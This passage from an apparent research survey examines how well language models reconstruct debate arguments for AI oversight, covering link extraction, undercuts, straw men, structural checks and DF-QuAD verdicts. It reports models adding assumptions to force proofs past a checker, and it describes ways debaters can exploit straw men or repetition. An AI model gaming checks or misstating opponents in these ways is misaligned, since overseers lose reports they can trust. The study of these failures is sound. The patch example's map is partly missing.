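| Three | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

When the models ranked the arguments without examples and without writing out the links, the correlation was only 0.11 on both sources. The average for the play appears to drop from one example to three because the one-example average excludes Command R+, which produced no usable list of links in that condition. The other three models averaged 0.59 in both conditions.

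Worked examples seem to help a lot, but GPT-4o's results suggest that they help by showing the format of the maps rather than by improving how well the model reads the arguments. On DebatePedia, it found 75% of the true links with no examples and 74% with one, but its precision rose from 0.36 to 0.74 because it drew fewer extra links. Each argument in these maps has at most one target, and a single example is enough to show that. Some of the extra links may have been reasonable readings that the format didn't allow. Learning the format would also explain why the first example raised the link scores so much but didn't improve the rankings.

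The structure of the debates may also make the task easier. In the breath-test debate, a rule that connected every argument to the opening claim would find the right target for four of the other seven arguments. Such a rule would be right less often in a real debate between two models, where most speeches answer the previous speech rather than the opening question.

Scores were clearly lower on longer acts. With three examples, the average F1 was 0.45 on the 39-argument act, 0.54 on the 33-argument act and 0.70 on the 11-argument act. GPT-4o scored 0.39 on the longest act and 0.90 on the shortest. The shortest act has only ten links, so each one accounts for about 0.10 of the score, but the pattern is what one would expect, because the last argument could be answering any of 38 earlier ones in the longest act and only ten in the shortest.

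The length of the individual arguments also mattered. With the simplest prompt, the ranking correlation on DebatePedia was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of the arguments and 0.24 for the longest. Adding three worked examples that included reasoning eliminated this difference, but did not entirely eliminate the effect of an argument's position in the debate. With these examples, the correlation was 0.41 for the earliest quarter of the arguments and 0.72 for the next, perhaps because the standing of an early argument depends on much of what comes later.

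The models also relied on the order of the speeches. Sanayei and colleagues rearranged the arguments without changing any links and had Llama 3 70B rank them again. With three worked examples and reasoning, its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. With reasoning but no examples, it fell from 0.24 to 0.06 on DebatePedia but only from 0.38 to 0.33 on the play. Proximity is a useful clue in conversation, where people mostly answer what someone has just said, but it is less useful when a debater saves an answer for a later turn or answers five points in one speech.

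Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best ones can do now. At the time, more reasoning did not help. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, did about as well as the best of the other four models on the play but worse than all of them on DebatePedia, partly because it often did not follow the required format.

### Attacks, supports and undercuts

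Sanayei and colleagues scored attacks and supports together, so their results don't show which are harder to find. In single-author essays, models do poorly on attacks, partly because attacks are rare. Rarity is less of a problem in an exchange, since attacks make up 55 of the 80 links in the play. But Baba and Chudziak cite evaluations in which models missed implicit criticism and matched arguments to the wrong claims, problems that don't depend on how rare attacks are.

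Speakers' names offer a partial check on the attack and support links a model extracts from a debate, because people rarely attack their own arguments or support their opponent's. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) used this check to compare two extraction methods. With prompting alone, 17.8% of the attacks the model found were between arguments by the same speaker, and 14.9% of the supports were between arguments by different speakers. When the method also used the probabilities the model gave to each label, these shares fell to 7.2% and 1.1%.

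Some of these links may be correct, since speakers sometimes concede a point or change their minds, but most are probably errors. This check relies only on speakers' names, so it misses cases where a model attaches an objection to the wrong argument by the right opponent.

People also find these links difficult to identify. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) had three experts on EU politics label pairs of arguments from the European Parliament as attack, support or neither. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, well below the figures for the play and DebatePedia. A model's score on real political debate would be hard to interpret, because the experts often disagree about what a speaker was answering.

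There is very little evidence on undercuts. The breath-test map shows one reason. It records argument 6 only as an attack on argument 5, so a model that thought argument 6 disputed the 20% figure would get full marks, even though argument 6 doesn't mention that figure. The misreading of the payment module objection could pass unnoticed in the same way. *AKReF* criticizes existing datasets for a similar problem. They don't record the rule behind an inference, which leaves no rule for an undercut to target. The argumentative microtexts, the source of the recycling example, do mark undercuts, but they are short texts by single authors.

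Pirozelli and colleagues evaluated undercuts directly. Their system classifies the target of each attack it finds as a claim or an inference. Two annotators rated its undercuts 2.90 out of 3 on average, and gave the same rating 88% of the time. However, only eight of the 42 textbook arguments contained undercuts, and the annotators accepted alternative interpretations. The system's 81% accuracy on links doesn't cover undercuts, because that test left out counterarguments.

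### How people and models defend themselves

A judge will probably meet undercuts often when models debate. Gajewska and colleagues took 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked the other's character, and had five models write their own replies to the same attacks. The models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025. In one condition they replied as ordinary debaters, and in the other they played the candidate under attack. "Rebuttal" here includes attacks on premises:

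| Who replied | Rebuttal | Undercut | Counterattack on character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Models as ordinary debaters | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Models playing the candidate | 76% | 7% | 17% |

As ordinary debaters, the models on average used undercuts twice as often as the candidates did and counterattacked about half as often. The models varied widely, however. Undercuts made up 27% of the replies from two of them but only 5% of those from Grok 4.1. Gajewska and colleagues attribute the lower rate of counterattacks to safety training, which is plausible, but they did not compare models with and without it.

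The labels also give some indirect evidence about reading. A human expert, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 each sorted the replies into the three types. Kappa with the expert was 0.62 for GPT-5.1 and 0.63 for Grok 4.1. This is respectable, but the expert and the models still disagreed about the type of a fair number of replies. The figures do not show whether undercuts caused more of the disagreement than other replies did.

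### Objections that nobody answers

An objection is *dropped* if no later speech answers it. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes TreeDebater, a debating system that tracks this much as human debaters do in their notes. Each new claim becomes a node in a tree, marked "proposed". When a later speech attacks the claim, the system changes the mark to "attacked" and adds the attack as a node underneath. An attack with no node underneath it has not been answered yet. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instead leaves this work to its AI judges, who are prompted to note every dropped argument and consider how much the omission weakens the side that dropped it.

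A speech can look like it answers an objection when it doesn't. Suppose the patch's defender had replied, "We ran all 400 tests again last night, and they all passed." The reply directly follows the objection and concerns the same tests, so a careless reader would mark the objection as answered. But it only defends the premise that the tests pass, which nobody attacked, and the payment module is still untested.

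Counterattacks raise a similar problem. In an example that Gajewska and colleagues adapt from the 2016 debates, Donald Trump says that Hillary Clinton lacks the stamina to be president. Clinton can answer by describing how much she travelled in office, or by calling Trump a corrupt liar. The paper treats both as defences, and in politics both may work. But Trump's honesty is relevant to Clinton's stamina only if his word is the only evidence the audience has. Otherwise, a judge should still count the objection as open after the counterattack.

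The map itself can cause the opposite mistake, treating an answered objection as dropped. In the breath-test debate, the map shows no reply to argument 3, that countries with random tests have seen no real fall in drunk driving. Yet the 20% reduction in crashes cited in argument 5 is evidence on the other side. The annotators recorded argument 5 as support for the opening claim, and since each argument has only one target, the map could not also show it as a reply. A missed link has the same effect. If each objection received a single reply and a model finds 70% of the replies, 30% of the answered objections will look dropped.

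An objection may be false or unimportant even when it is correctly identified as dropped. Competitive debaters often treat silence as concession, but a judge who wants the right answer cannot. An objection raised in the final speech always goes unanswered because nobody speaks after it. When the judge can ask for another turn, the most useful response to a dropped objection is to ask the side that ignored it to answer.

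### Misstating the other side

A debater may also deliberately treat an undercut as a rebuttal. The patch's defender might say, "My opponent claims this patch will break payments, but has not shown a single failed payment." The objector claimed only that the tests skip the payment module. The defender has replaced this with a straw man, a stronger claim that is easy to dismiss for lack of evidence. A judge who does not go back to the objector's words may think the defender has won the point.

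No published study appears to measure how often models misstate an opponent's argument in a debate, or how often human or model judges fail to notice. The available evidence comes from related tasks.

People seem to have trouble describing opposing views fairly and recognising straw men. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Yeomans in which people often struggled with both, even when they had an incentive to describe the other side accurately. It also cites research suggesting that a straw man works better when its wording stays close to the original. Liu and colleagues included straw men among the fallacies in their detective-story debates. Only 30% of judges could say afterwards which side had used a manipulation, and 11% could name its type, but these figures cover all the manipulations and there is no separate figure for straw men.

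Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tested whether fallacious arguments could make models abandon correct answers. They used factual questions that a model had answered correctly, excluding any on which it switched to the wrong answer after a bare assertion. They then gave the model as many as three arguments for the wrong answer, all using the same fallacy. On one set of questions, GPT-4 kept its correct answer 61% of the time against straw-man arguments and 71% of the time on average across ten fallacies. The figures were 46% and 70% for Llama-3.1-405B, and 86% and 90% for DeepSeek-V3.

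These are old models, and the arguments used invented facts as well as fallacies, so the invented facts may have persuaded the models in some cases. The test also had no opponent whose words the model could compare with the straw man, so it measures whether a model gives in rather than whether it notices a misstatement.

*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring misstatement itself. A model received a proposition and one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and wrote a short argument for that position. A second copy of the model then read the argument and chose the position it expressed. Over 112 propositions, GPT-5.4 recovered the original position 59% of the time and put the writer on the wrong side in less than 2% of cases. But the reported results imply that about 82% of the moderate positions were read as strong ones. Asking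 the model to review its work and giving it more time to reason raised the overall recovery rate to 78% and lowered the share of exaggerated positions to about 30%.

These errors could arise in the writing or in the reading. In a small follow-up, nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether to abandon the use of AI. When the intended position was "disagree", the majority of readers never saw strong disagreement, but GPT-5.4 consistently did, so the error was in its reading. When the intended position was "agree", all 20 arguments argued for the opposite side, so the error was in the writing. One proposition is too few to show which problem is more common. If models exaggerate in the same way in debates, a debater could attack a stronger claim than its opponent made, even if the debater doesn't intend to mislead.

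Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Argument Collapse*, where they used Gemini 3 Flash to extract the main argument and supporting points from opinion essays. One of the researchers checked 30 essays by human writers. All 30 main arguments matched the text, all 134 supporting points appeared in the essays, and no important ones were missing. With only 30 main arguments checked, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. The check may also have passed summaries that stated a point too strongly, the error *Stance Drift* found most often. The task also gave the model no incentive to make the essays look weak, whereas a debater gains from presenting a weak version of the other side's argument.

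Unlike an essay, a debate lets the opponent object to being misquoted, but only while the opponent has a turn left. A judge should therefore be especially careful to check the last speaker's claims about the other side against the transcript.

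## Checking whether a reconstruction is right

A judge who has to compare a map with the transcript can leave part of the work to software. A short program will find every fault that shows in the map's structure. Finding the other faults requires comparing the map with what the speakers said, which no program can do with certainty. The structural checks are the most certain and take the least effort, so it makes sense to run them first.

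### Four checks on a faulty map

Here is a poor reconstruction of the patch dispute:

Consider a reconstruction whose main claim is that a patch is safe to deploy. Three claims support it directly. The first is that the patch passed all 400 tests, the second is that every test run on the patch succeeded, and the third is that the engineer who reviewed the patch approved it. The reconstruction also lists the main claim as support for the third claim. One claim attacks the main claim, which is that the patch will break the payment module.

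(6) The patch does not touch the payment module.
```

It has seven faults:

| Fault | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| Claim 6 has no link to anything. | Graph rules |
| Claim 1 supports claim 4, which supports claim 1. | Graph rules |
| No premise connects passing the tests with being safe. | Solver |
| The objector never said that the patch would break anything. | Comparison with the source, for accuracy |
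| The engineer's ten years of experience are missing. | Comparison with the source, for completeness |
| Claim 3 repeats claim 2. | Comparison with the source, for parsimony |
| Nobody said that the engineer approved the patch. | Comparison with the source finds the addition, and a person decides whether to keep it |

*Graph rules* forbid cycles and stray claims. A program follows the links and reports where a rule fails. Pirozelli and colleagues forbid cycles because a premise that rests on its own conclusion gives no independent reason for it. Their system lets the model choose premises only from claims it has not yet placed. The system then looks for a place for any leftover claims and merges those that would form a cycle. The resulting map always follows the rules, but it may misrepresent the argument. If the defender argued in a circle, an accurate map would contain a cycle, and merging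 the claims would hide the fault from the judge.

Stray claims can change a verdict. In the map above, the stray reply makes the objection look unanswered. *Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat system that draws a map for each answer and has other models vote on it. In the paper's demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request to review a paper that month. The first draft left both supporting claims unconnected to the main claim, so only the attacks counted. Two of the three model judges rejected the draft and the third passed it, whereas a program that follows the links would have rejected it every time.

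The solver should run after the graph rules because a circular argument is valid. If claim 1 is one of its own premises, it follows from them. Once the cycle is removed, the solver shows that the patch could pass its tests, have the engineer's approval and still be unsafe. Adding the premise "Any patch that passes its tests is safe" would make the argument valid, but nobody in the dispute made such a broad claim.

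A solver's guarantee covers only the formulas it receives, which a model has to write. Single translations seem fairly reliable. In the study by Ryu and colleagues, a human expert checked 209 of the translations and found 99% correct. But as *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out, an ambiguous sentence may have no single correct formula. For example, "safe" might mean free of serious faults, or no riskier than the software already running.

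The model can also make a proof succeed by changing what it has to prove. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, 303 logic problems written in English. When the models translated and proved in a single pass, they usually reported failure rather than force a proof. In another set-up, the models first produced a fixed translation and then tried to prove the conclusion from it. GPT-5 added assumptions in 107 of 909 of these runs, and in more than half of those 107 it assumed the conclusion. The proof checker accepts such a proof, but comparing the assumptions before and after the proof attempt reveals the change.

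Mistranslations are harder to find. In one run, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and Claude Opus 4.5, which was checking for such errors, missed it.

*Comparison with the source* covers accuracy, completeness and parsimony. Ryu and colleagues separated these criteria because too many faults went undetected with a single broad question about faithfulness. A reconstruction is accurate if each premise and the conclusion match what the author meant, complete if it includes every premise the argument needs, and parsimonious if it has no unnecessary premises. The solver's pruning would not remove the repetition in the patch map, because claims 2 and 3 could each be used in a proof.

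For a debate, the comparison also has to cover the links. Suppose a reviewer corrects claim 5 to "The tests do not cover the payment module" but leaves it as an attack on the conclusion. Every sentence in the map is now accurate, but claim 5 is still shown as a rebuttal when it is an undercut.

The result of this comparison is an estimate, whoever makes it. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) notes that no procedure can decide whether one ordinary text supports another. Human review is therefore the remaining option for the cases that matter most, such as deciding whether to keep the claim that the engineer approved the patch.

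### When a model does the checking

Many systems skip this order and leave all the checking to a second model. In *CAF-Gen* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026), one copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro converted 402 annotated essays into more detailed maps while another copy reviewed them. The reviewer accepted 34.6% of the maps at the first attempt and 91.3% within five rounds, but these rates don't measure how many of the maps were right. The researchers compared the first and final versions for ten essays and preferred the final one each time, though they found some of the reviewer's objections debatable or too strict.

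They measured the problem in October 2026. For *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak took the human-made maps of 112 argumentative microtexts, the short texts that include the recycling example, and put one structural defect at a time into copies of them. Gemini 3.7 Flash then reviewed each map three times:

| Defect | Maps | Found in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
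| A required entry is missing | 111 | 93% |
| Two items share an identifier | 111 | 100% |
| A link leads to something that does not exist | 112 | 100% |
| Claims support each other in a cycle | 70 | 97% |

So the model is good at finding these defects, at least in maps of three to ten claims. Debates can contain many more claims, and earlier research found that models reason worse about larger graphs.

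The model reviewer wrongly reported structural faults in 11 of the 112 unaltered maps (9.8%). On 6.2% of these maps, its verdict changed between identical requests. A simple program made no mistakes on either set, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had defined the defects by the rules the program enforces. The program took about a millisecond per map, while the model took nearly three seconds.

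A false objection rate of one in ten matters most when the maps are mostly sound. If 90 of every 100 maps were sound, the reviewer would reject about nine of them along with the ten faulty ones, so nearly half of its rejections would be mistaken. If rejected maps are then sent back for revision, the revision could make a sound map worse.

Some of the false objections involved undercuts. The format records an undercut as an exception that blocks an argument, but the reviewer sometimes treated the exception as support for that argument, even though the prompt explained the format. The reviewer objected to 13.8% of the maps with exceptions (eight maps) and 5.6% of the others (three maps). With so few maps, the difference could be due to chance. Still, a reviewer that mistakes undercuts for support could damage the links that a debate judge most needs.

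Bąba and Chudziak propose a layered arrangement in which each map reaches a more expensive check only after passing the cheaper ones:

1. A program applies the graph rules and confirms that each quoted claim appears in the source.
2. A solver works out whether the main claim survives the attacks on the map. This is a different question from validity. A map whose main claim fails goes forward with a warning.
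3. A model compares the map with the text.
4. Two models debate the cases on which the system is unsure.
5. People decide what is still open.

In the faulty patch map, the second layer would show that claim 5 defeats the conclusion, which might prompt someone to look for the missing reply. The researchers have not yet built or tested this layer. The limit on debate is based on their earlier experiment with essay links, where debating only the doubtful pairs worked better than debating them all.

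The October study also shows that a program can enforce only the rules somebody has written down. When Gemini 3.7 Flash produced its own maps, it always used a permitted value where an entry had a fixed list of them. The name of the argumentation scheme had no such list, and 24 of the 112 maps contained a scheme that does not exist, such as "undercutter argument". A list of permitted names would have let the program catch these errors.

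### What a low score can mean

A program can check a reconstruction for cycles without reference answers. But to measure how accurately a model reconstructs arguments, researchers need reference answers and a way to compare the model's answers with them, and either can distort the result.

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, July 2026) describes a benchmark that compares models' reconstructions with reference answers. The arguments come from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The model receives a passage and either an argument's premises or its conclusion, and has to supply the other. The benchmark uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to determine which of the model's claims match the reference answer. Across twelve models, average F1 ranged from 0.39 to 0.51, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest.

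The researchers then read Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning to see where it lost points. Models were prompted for all the conclusions that the premises supported, and they often listed three to six when the reference had one. A model that lists four conclusions, one of them right, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, for an F1 of 0.40. In another case, the reference conclusion was that deception and breaking promises are both wrong even when they cause no pain. Models often stated this as two separate conclusions, and the scorer gave them zero.

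Telling models how many premises to give had the largest effect:

| Model | Gain in F1 | F1 when asked for all premises | F1 when told the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Kierans and colleagues conclude that the format of the answers caused much of the low scoring. They are probably right, but the number of premises is also information about the argument. Someone reconstructing a new argument has to decide which claims it needs without being told how many there are. The gain of about 0.15 therefore reflects both the format and this information. It matters little to a judge if a model splits one premise into two, but it matters more if the model includes a claim that the argument does not use.

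When models could give only one conclusion, GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 0.667 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.200, a gap that is hard to attribute to long lists. With one guess and one reference answer, F1 is the share of guesses that match, so Gemini's guess matched one time in five. Gemini may have stated conclusions more generally than the reference did, which the researchers noticed in some answers. When they gave five models the same improved instructions, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58, and GPT-5.1 kept a clear lead on finding conclusions.

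The scorer agreed only moderately with a human (a kappa of 0.52), so differences of a few hundredths between models mean little. The researchers chose the scorer using answers from just two models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, and it may be less reliable on answers written in another style. No people took the test, so nobody knows whether 0.51 is far below what a philosopher would score.

### Reading an argument or remembering it

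Kierans and colleagues also removed the passage from the questions that ask for a conclusion. This barely lowered scores and often raised them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained between 0.13 and 0.27, depending on how much other context it had, and GPT-5.1 rose from 0.544 to 0.679 when the prompt named the theory. The changes for the Claude models were small and mixed. The researchers think the models had already learned these famous arguments in training, and that the passage mostly led them to list extra claims.

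But a model might also work out the conclusion from the premises, which it still had. One question is about the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users perfect pleasure but cuts them off from reality. According to the premises, refusing the machine is rational because friendship and knowledge have value apart from pleasure. Someone who had never heard of the machine could infer from them that pleasure is not the only thing valuable in itself.

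A good score on these questions does not show that the model read the passage. A better test would be to change the passage so that a familiar argument reaches an unfamiliar conclusion, and check whether the answer changes. It would also help to ask for the premises without showing the passage, since a model given only the conclusion has much less to reason from.

Whether a model relies on memory matters for oversight because a dispute about a new patch has no well-known version to remember. A model that relies on memory could also misread a debater who changes a familiar argument in an unusual way. It might credit the debater with the standard argument even though the debater left out a premise it needs.

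### When several maps are acceptable

Even a perfect reader would not always match the reference answer. Betz and Richardson (2021), in *DeepA2*, give two reconstructions of a short text that says destroying human embryos is unethical because it is wrong to kill innocent human beings:

| First version | Second version |
|---|---|
| It is impermissible to kill innocent human beings. | It is wrong to kill innocent human beings. |
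| The human embryo is an innocent human being. | If that is wrong, it is wrong to kill a human embryo. |
| So it is impermissible to kill the human embryo. | So it is wrong to kill a human embryo. |

Both reconstructions are valid, and Betz and Richardson consider them equally legitimate. They explain that a reconstruction has to be a good argument and stay close to the text, and that these aims often conflict. The first version is more useful to a judge, though, because it states the claim that critics are most likely to dispute, that an embryo is an innocent human being, while the second includes it only in an "if" clause.

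When people disagree, more than one answer is often reasonable. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three human coders apply the same instructions to texts from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on the texts that also divided people. Clearer instructions improved agreement. The task was to put texts into one of two categories, which is much easier than mapping an argument, but the findings probably apply there too. When a model differs from one annotator, the cause may be the text or the instructions.

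The reference answer can also be poor. Qwen3.7-Max wrote all the reference arguments in the benchmark by Kierans and colleagues. Human reviewers removed about a third of them but added no alternative readings. One of the remaining arguments defends virtue ethics against the charge of selfishness, but its first listed premise is the charge itself. A model that correctly left the charge out of the premises would score lower on recall.

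Hand-made references have problems too. *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery* (2026) reports a blind test of a benchmark's original debate summaries against new ones by the researchers. The two annotators preferred the new version in all six comparisons.

One response is to score a map against several acceptable references, as *Towards an Argument Mining Pipeline Transforming Texts to Argument Graphs* (2020) suggested. Another is to ask people whether a map is acceptable. Pirozelli and colleagues did this for their textbook arguments, and two annotators gave the maps 2.96 out of 3 for completeness and 2.92 for faithfulness. The same system's link score on essays was close to zero under exact matching. The essays were longer and harder, so the scoring method explains only part of the gap. Ratings can also be too generous, because a reader open to alternatives may approve a plausible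 map without noticing its errors.

Models also give different maps of the same text from one run to the next. Pirozelli and colleagues suggest generating several and keeping the most coherent. This is risky for oversight, because the most coherent map may be one in which the model has repaired a bad argument. For example, Betz and Richardson trained a small model to turn any text, even a fallacious one, into a valid argument. By choosing among its alternative reconstructions, they could find a valid one for virtually every text in their artificial dataset.

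It would be safer to use differences between runs to decide what a person should check, much as Nakamura and colleagues propose for labels. If four maps show the objection about the payment module as an undercut and one shows it as a rebuttal, a reviewer should read that exchange. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

### What an accuracy claim should report

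A claim that a model reconstructs arguments accurately should state:

- the model's version and date, the full prompt, and any help it received, such as the number of premises or a list of the correct components;
- whether the model could have seen the arguments in training, and how it scores when the source text is missing or altered;
- who or what wrote the reference answers, how far people agree on them, and how well people do on the same task;
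- how the scoring treats split, merged and reworded claims, and how often the scorer agrees with people on each model's answers;
- separate results for premises, supports, attacks and undercuts, with the variation between runs;
- for a model that reviews maps, how often it objects to correct ones.

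## Reaching a verdict from a reconstructed argument

A judge can read an argument map and decide the verdict, or a program can calculate the strength of the main claim from the claims around it. The program always gives the same result for the same map, and anyone can trace that result to particular claims and links. But only a judge can notice that a premise looks odd. If the map includes the claim that the engineer approved the patch, a judge may ask where anyone said so, while the program will count the approval as one more reason.

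### Calculating the strength of a claim

Several recent systems use a formula called DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Antonio Rago and colleagues published in 2016. Every claim on the map starts with a *base score* from 0 to 1 for how believable it is on its own. The calculation begins with the claims that nothing supports or attacks and works towards the main claim. The strength of those first claims is their base score.

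For each claim, the program combines the strengths of its supporters into one number, s, and the strengths of its attackers into another, a. It then moves the claim's base score, b, towards 1 or 0:

```
Combined strength of v₁ … vₙ  =  1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ)     (0 if there are none)

If s > a:     strength = b + (1 − b) × (s − a)
Otherwise:    strength = b − b × (a − s)
```

Take a claim with a base score of 0.5, one supporter at 0.6 and one attacker at 0.6. Two common mapping errors change its strength as follows:

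| Map | s | a | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Attack missing | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80 |
| Attack labelled as support | 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.92 |

If a claim needs a strength above 0.5 to be accepted, the correct map leads to rejection and both faulty maps lead to acceptance. With a base score of 0.9, the three strengths would be 0.90, 0.96 and 0.98, so the errors would not change the verdict.

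DF-QuAD cannot directly represent an undercut, because its links run from one claim to another and an undercut attacks a link. The nearest option is to draw the undercut as an attack on the premise. Suppose the test result, at 0.6, is the only support for deploying the patch, and the objection about the payment module has a strength of 0.8. Drawn as an attack on the test result, the objection reduces that premise to 0.12 and leaves the conclusion at 0.56, whereas drawn as a rebuttal, it reduces the conclusion to 0.40. Whether the conclusion is accepted or rejected therefore depends on where the map places the objection. An undercut of a conclusion's only support can lower the conclusion to its base score but not below it.

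*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of the formula that suits undercuts better. Each link has a weight from 0 to 1, and the program multiplies a claim's strength by that weight before passing it along the link. An undercut could then lower the weight of the link from the tests to safety without casting doubt on the test result. Yin and colleagues also calculate how sensitive the main claim's strength is to each weight. They tried this only on artificial maps, but an overseer could use the same calculation to decide which links to check first.

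The formula also counts every supporting claim as a separate reason. If the claim that the patch passed its tests appears twice in a map, with a score of 0.6 each time, the conclusion's score rises from 0.80 to 0.92 without any new evidence. A debater could exploit this by making the same point in different words.

### How errors add up

Suppose a verdict depends on eight premises and a model reconstructs each one correctly with probability 0.95. If the errors are independent, all eight are right with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general rule, (1 − ε)ᴺ for N steps that each fail with probability ε. For twenty premises the probability is about 0.36, so a reconstruction of that length would be more likely than not to contain an error.

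But errors in a map are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands what the payment module is will probably misread every claim about it. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016) found that mistakes about links also made an early system worse at telling claims from premises. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a similar objection to the independence assumption for text generation, since a model can look back at what it has already written. Without assuming independence, an accuracy of 95% per premise implies only that all eight premises are right between 60% and 95% of the time. The figure is 60% if no two errors occur in the same map and 95% if errors always occur together.

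Many errors also concern points that don't decide the verdict. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) describes this for test questions whose answer options combine several statements. Misjudging one statement can lead to the wrong verdict on an option that joins its statements with "and", but it may make no difference if they are joined with "or". Linked and convergent premises differ in much the same way. In the patch dispute, a map that gave the engineer nine years of experience instead of ten would do no harm, but a map that left out the reply about the payment module would.

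A correct reconstruction does not guarantee a correct verdict. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) reports on a system that sorts and groups the comments in reviews of scientific papers before deciding whether they are right. When reviewers and the paper's authors disagreed about a comment, the system's final decision was wrong 31% of the time if the earlier steps had no mistakes and 47% of the time if they did. Some of that difference may be due to difficult papers, which cause trouble at every step. Only 16% of the final errors were in entries with earlier mistakes. The rest arose in the judging itself, so perfect sorting and grouping would not have prevented them.

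### Verdicts from arguments that models generate

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, applied DF-QuAD to maps that a model generates itself. Their system, called an ArgLLM, takes a claim such as "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain" and writes one argument for it and one against. The model rates how convincing each argument is, and DF-QuAD computes a verdict from these ratings. In a deeper version, each argument gets a supporting argument and an attacking one. Because the model generates the arguments, the results don't show how well it would reconstruct someone else's.

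Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MArgE*, extended the method to several models. Three small open-weight models each write up to three arguments about a claim, the system merges them into one map, and GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, rates them. Both studies used sets of 500 claims, half of them true, about common misconceptions, questions that take several steps, and medicine. These are the accuracies with a single layer of arguments:

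| System | Misconceptions | Several steps | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Freedman and colleagues** | | | |
| GPT-4o mini, asked directly | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| ArgLLM with GPT-4o mini, claim starts at 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| ArgLLM with GPT-4o mini, model rates the claim | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| **Ng and colleagues** | | | |
| GPT-4o mini, better of two prompts | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
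| MArgE, GPT-4o mini rates the claim | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

A verdict based on the arguments alone is less accurate than GPT-4o mini's direct answer. Most of the accuracy comes from the model's own rating of the claim, which added about 13 points on average in MArgE. In the Kepler example, the supporting argument scored 0.85, the attacking argument 0.70, and the claim ended at 0.75. Under the DF-QuAD rule, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so the arguments raised its score by only about 0.04. The arguments did not help GPT-4o, a stronger model, which was right on 85% of the medical claims when asked directly, 83% with one layer of arguments and 80% with two.

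MArgE gave steadier results than a judge reading a debate. When GPT-4o mini judged debates about misconceptions between pairs of the small models, its accuracy ranged from 59% to 84%, depending on which model spoke first and which side each took. MArgE's accuracy stayed between 81% and 83% with the same pairs, probably in part because it doesn't assign the models sides. Merging nearly identical arguments lowered MArgE's accuracy by 0.8 points on average. Repetition therefore seems to have done little harm, but nothing in this setup encouraged the models to repeat themselves in order to win.

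Freedman and colleagues value the method mainly because people can contest its verdicts. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user who spotted the fallacy in that argument could reverse the verdict by lowering the score to 0.5. They also proved that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side can never weaken the claim. They call the method's explanations faithful because the verdict is calculated from them. This differs from the faithfulness of a reconstruction, since a verdict could also be calculated from an argument map that misstates every speaker.

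*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application in which users can change the scores or add arguments and watch the verdict change. Nowak and colleagues' chat system works similarly. In their example about a request to review a paper, raising one score from 0.60 to 0.90 moved the case for accepting from 40% to 52%. Letting users make such changes helps when they know more than the model. In oversight, the judge often knows less and could just as easily change a correct score as fix a wrong one.

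Nowak and colleagues also checked whether building a map makes a model's answers worse. They compared maps with ordinary step-by-step reasoning for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 on three benchmarks and found no systematic gain or loss. The largest losses, about five points, occurred when DeepSeek used two of the map types on multi-step questions.

### Text, graph or formula

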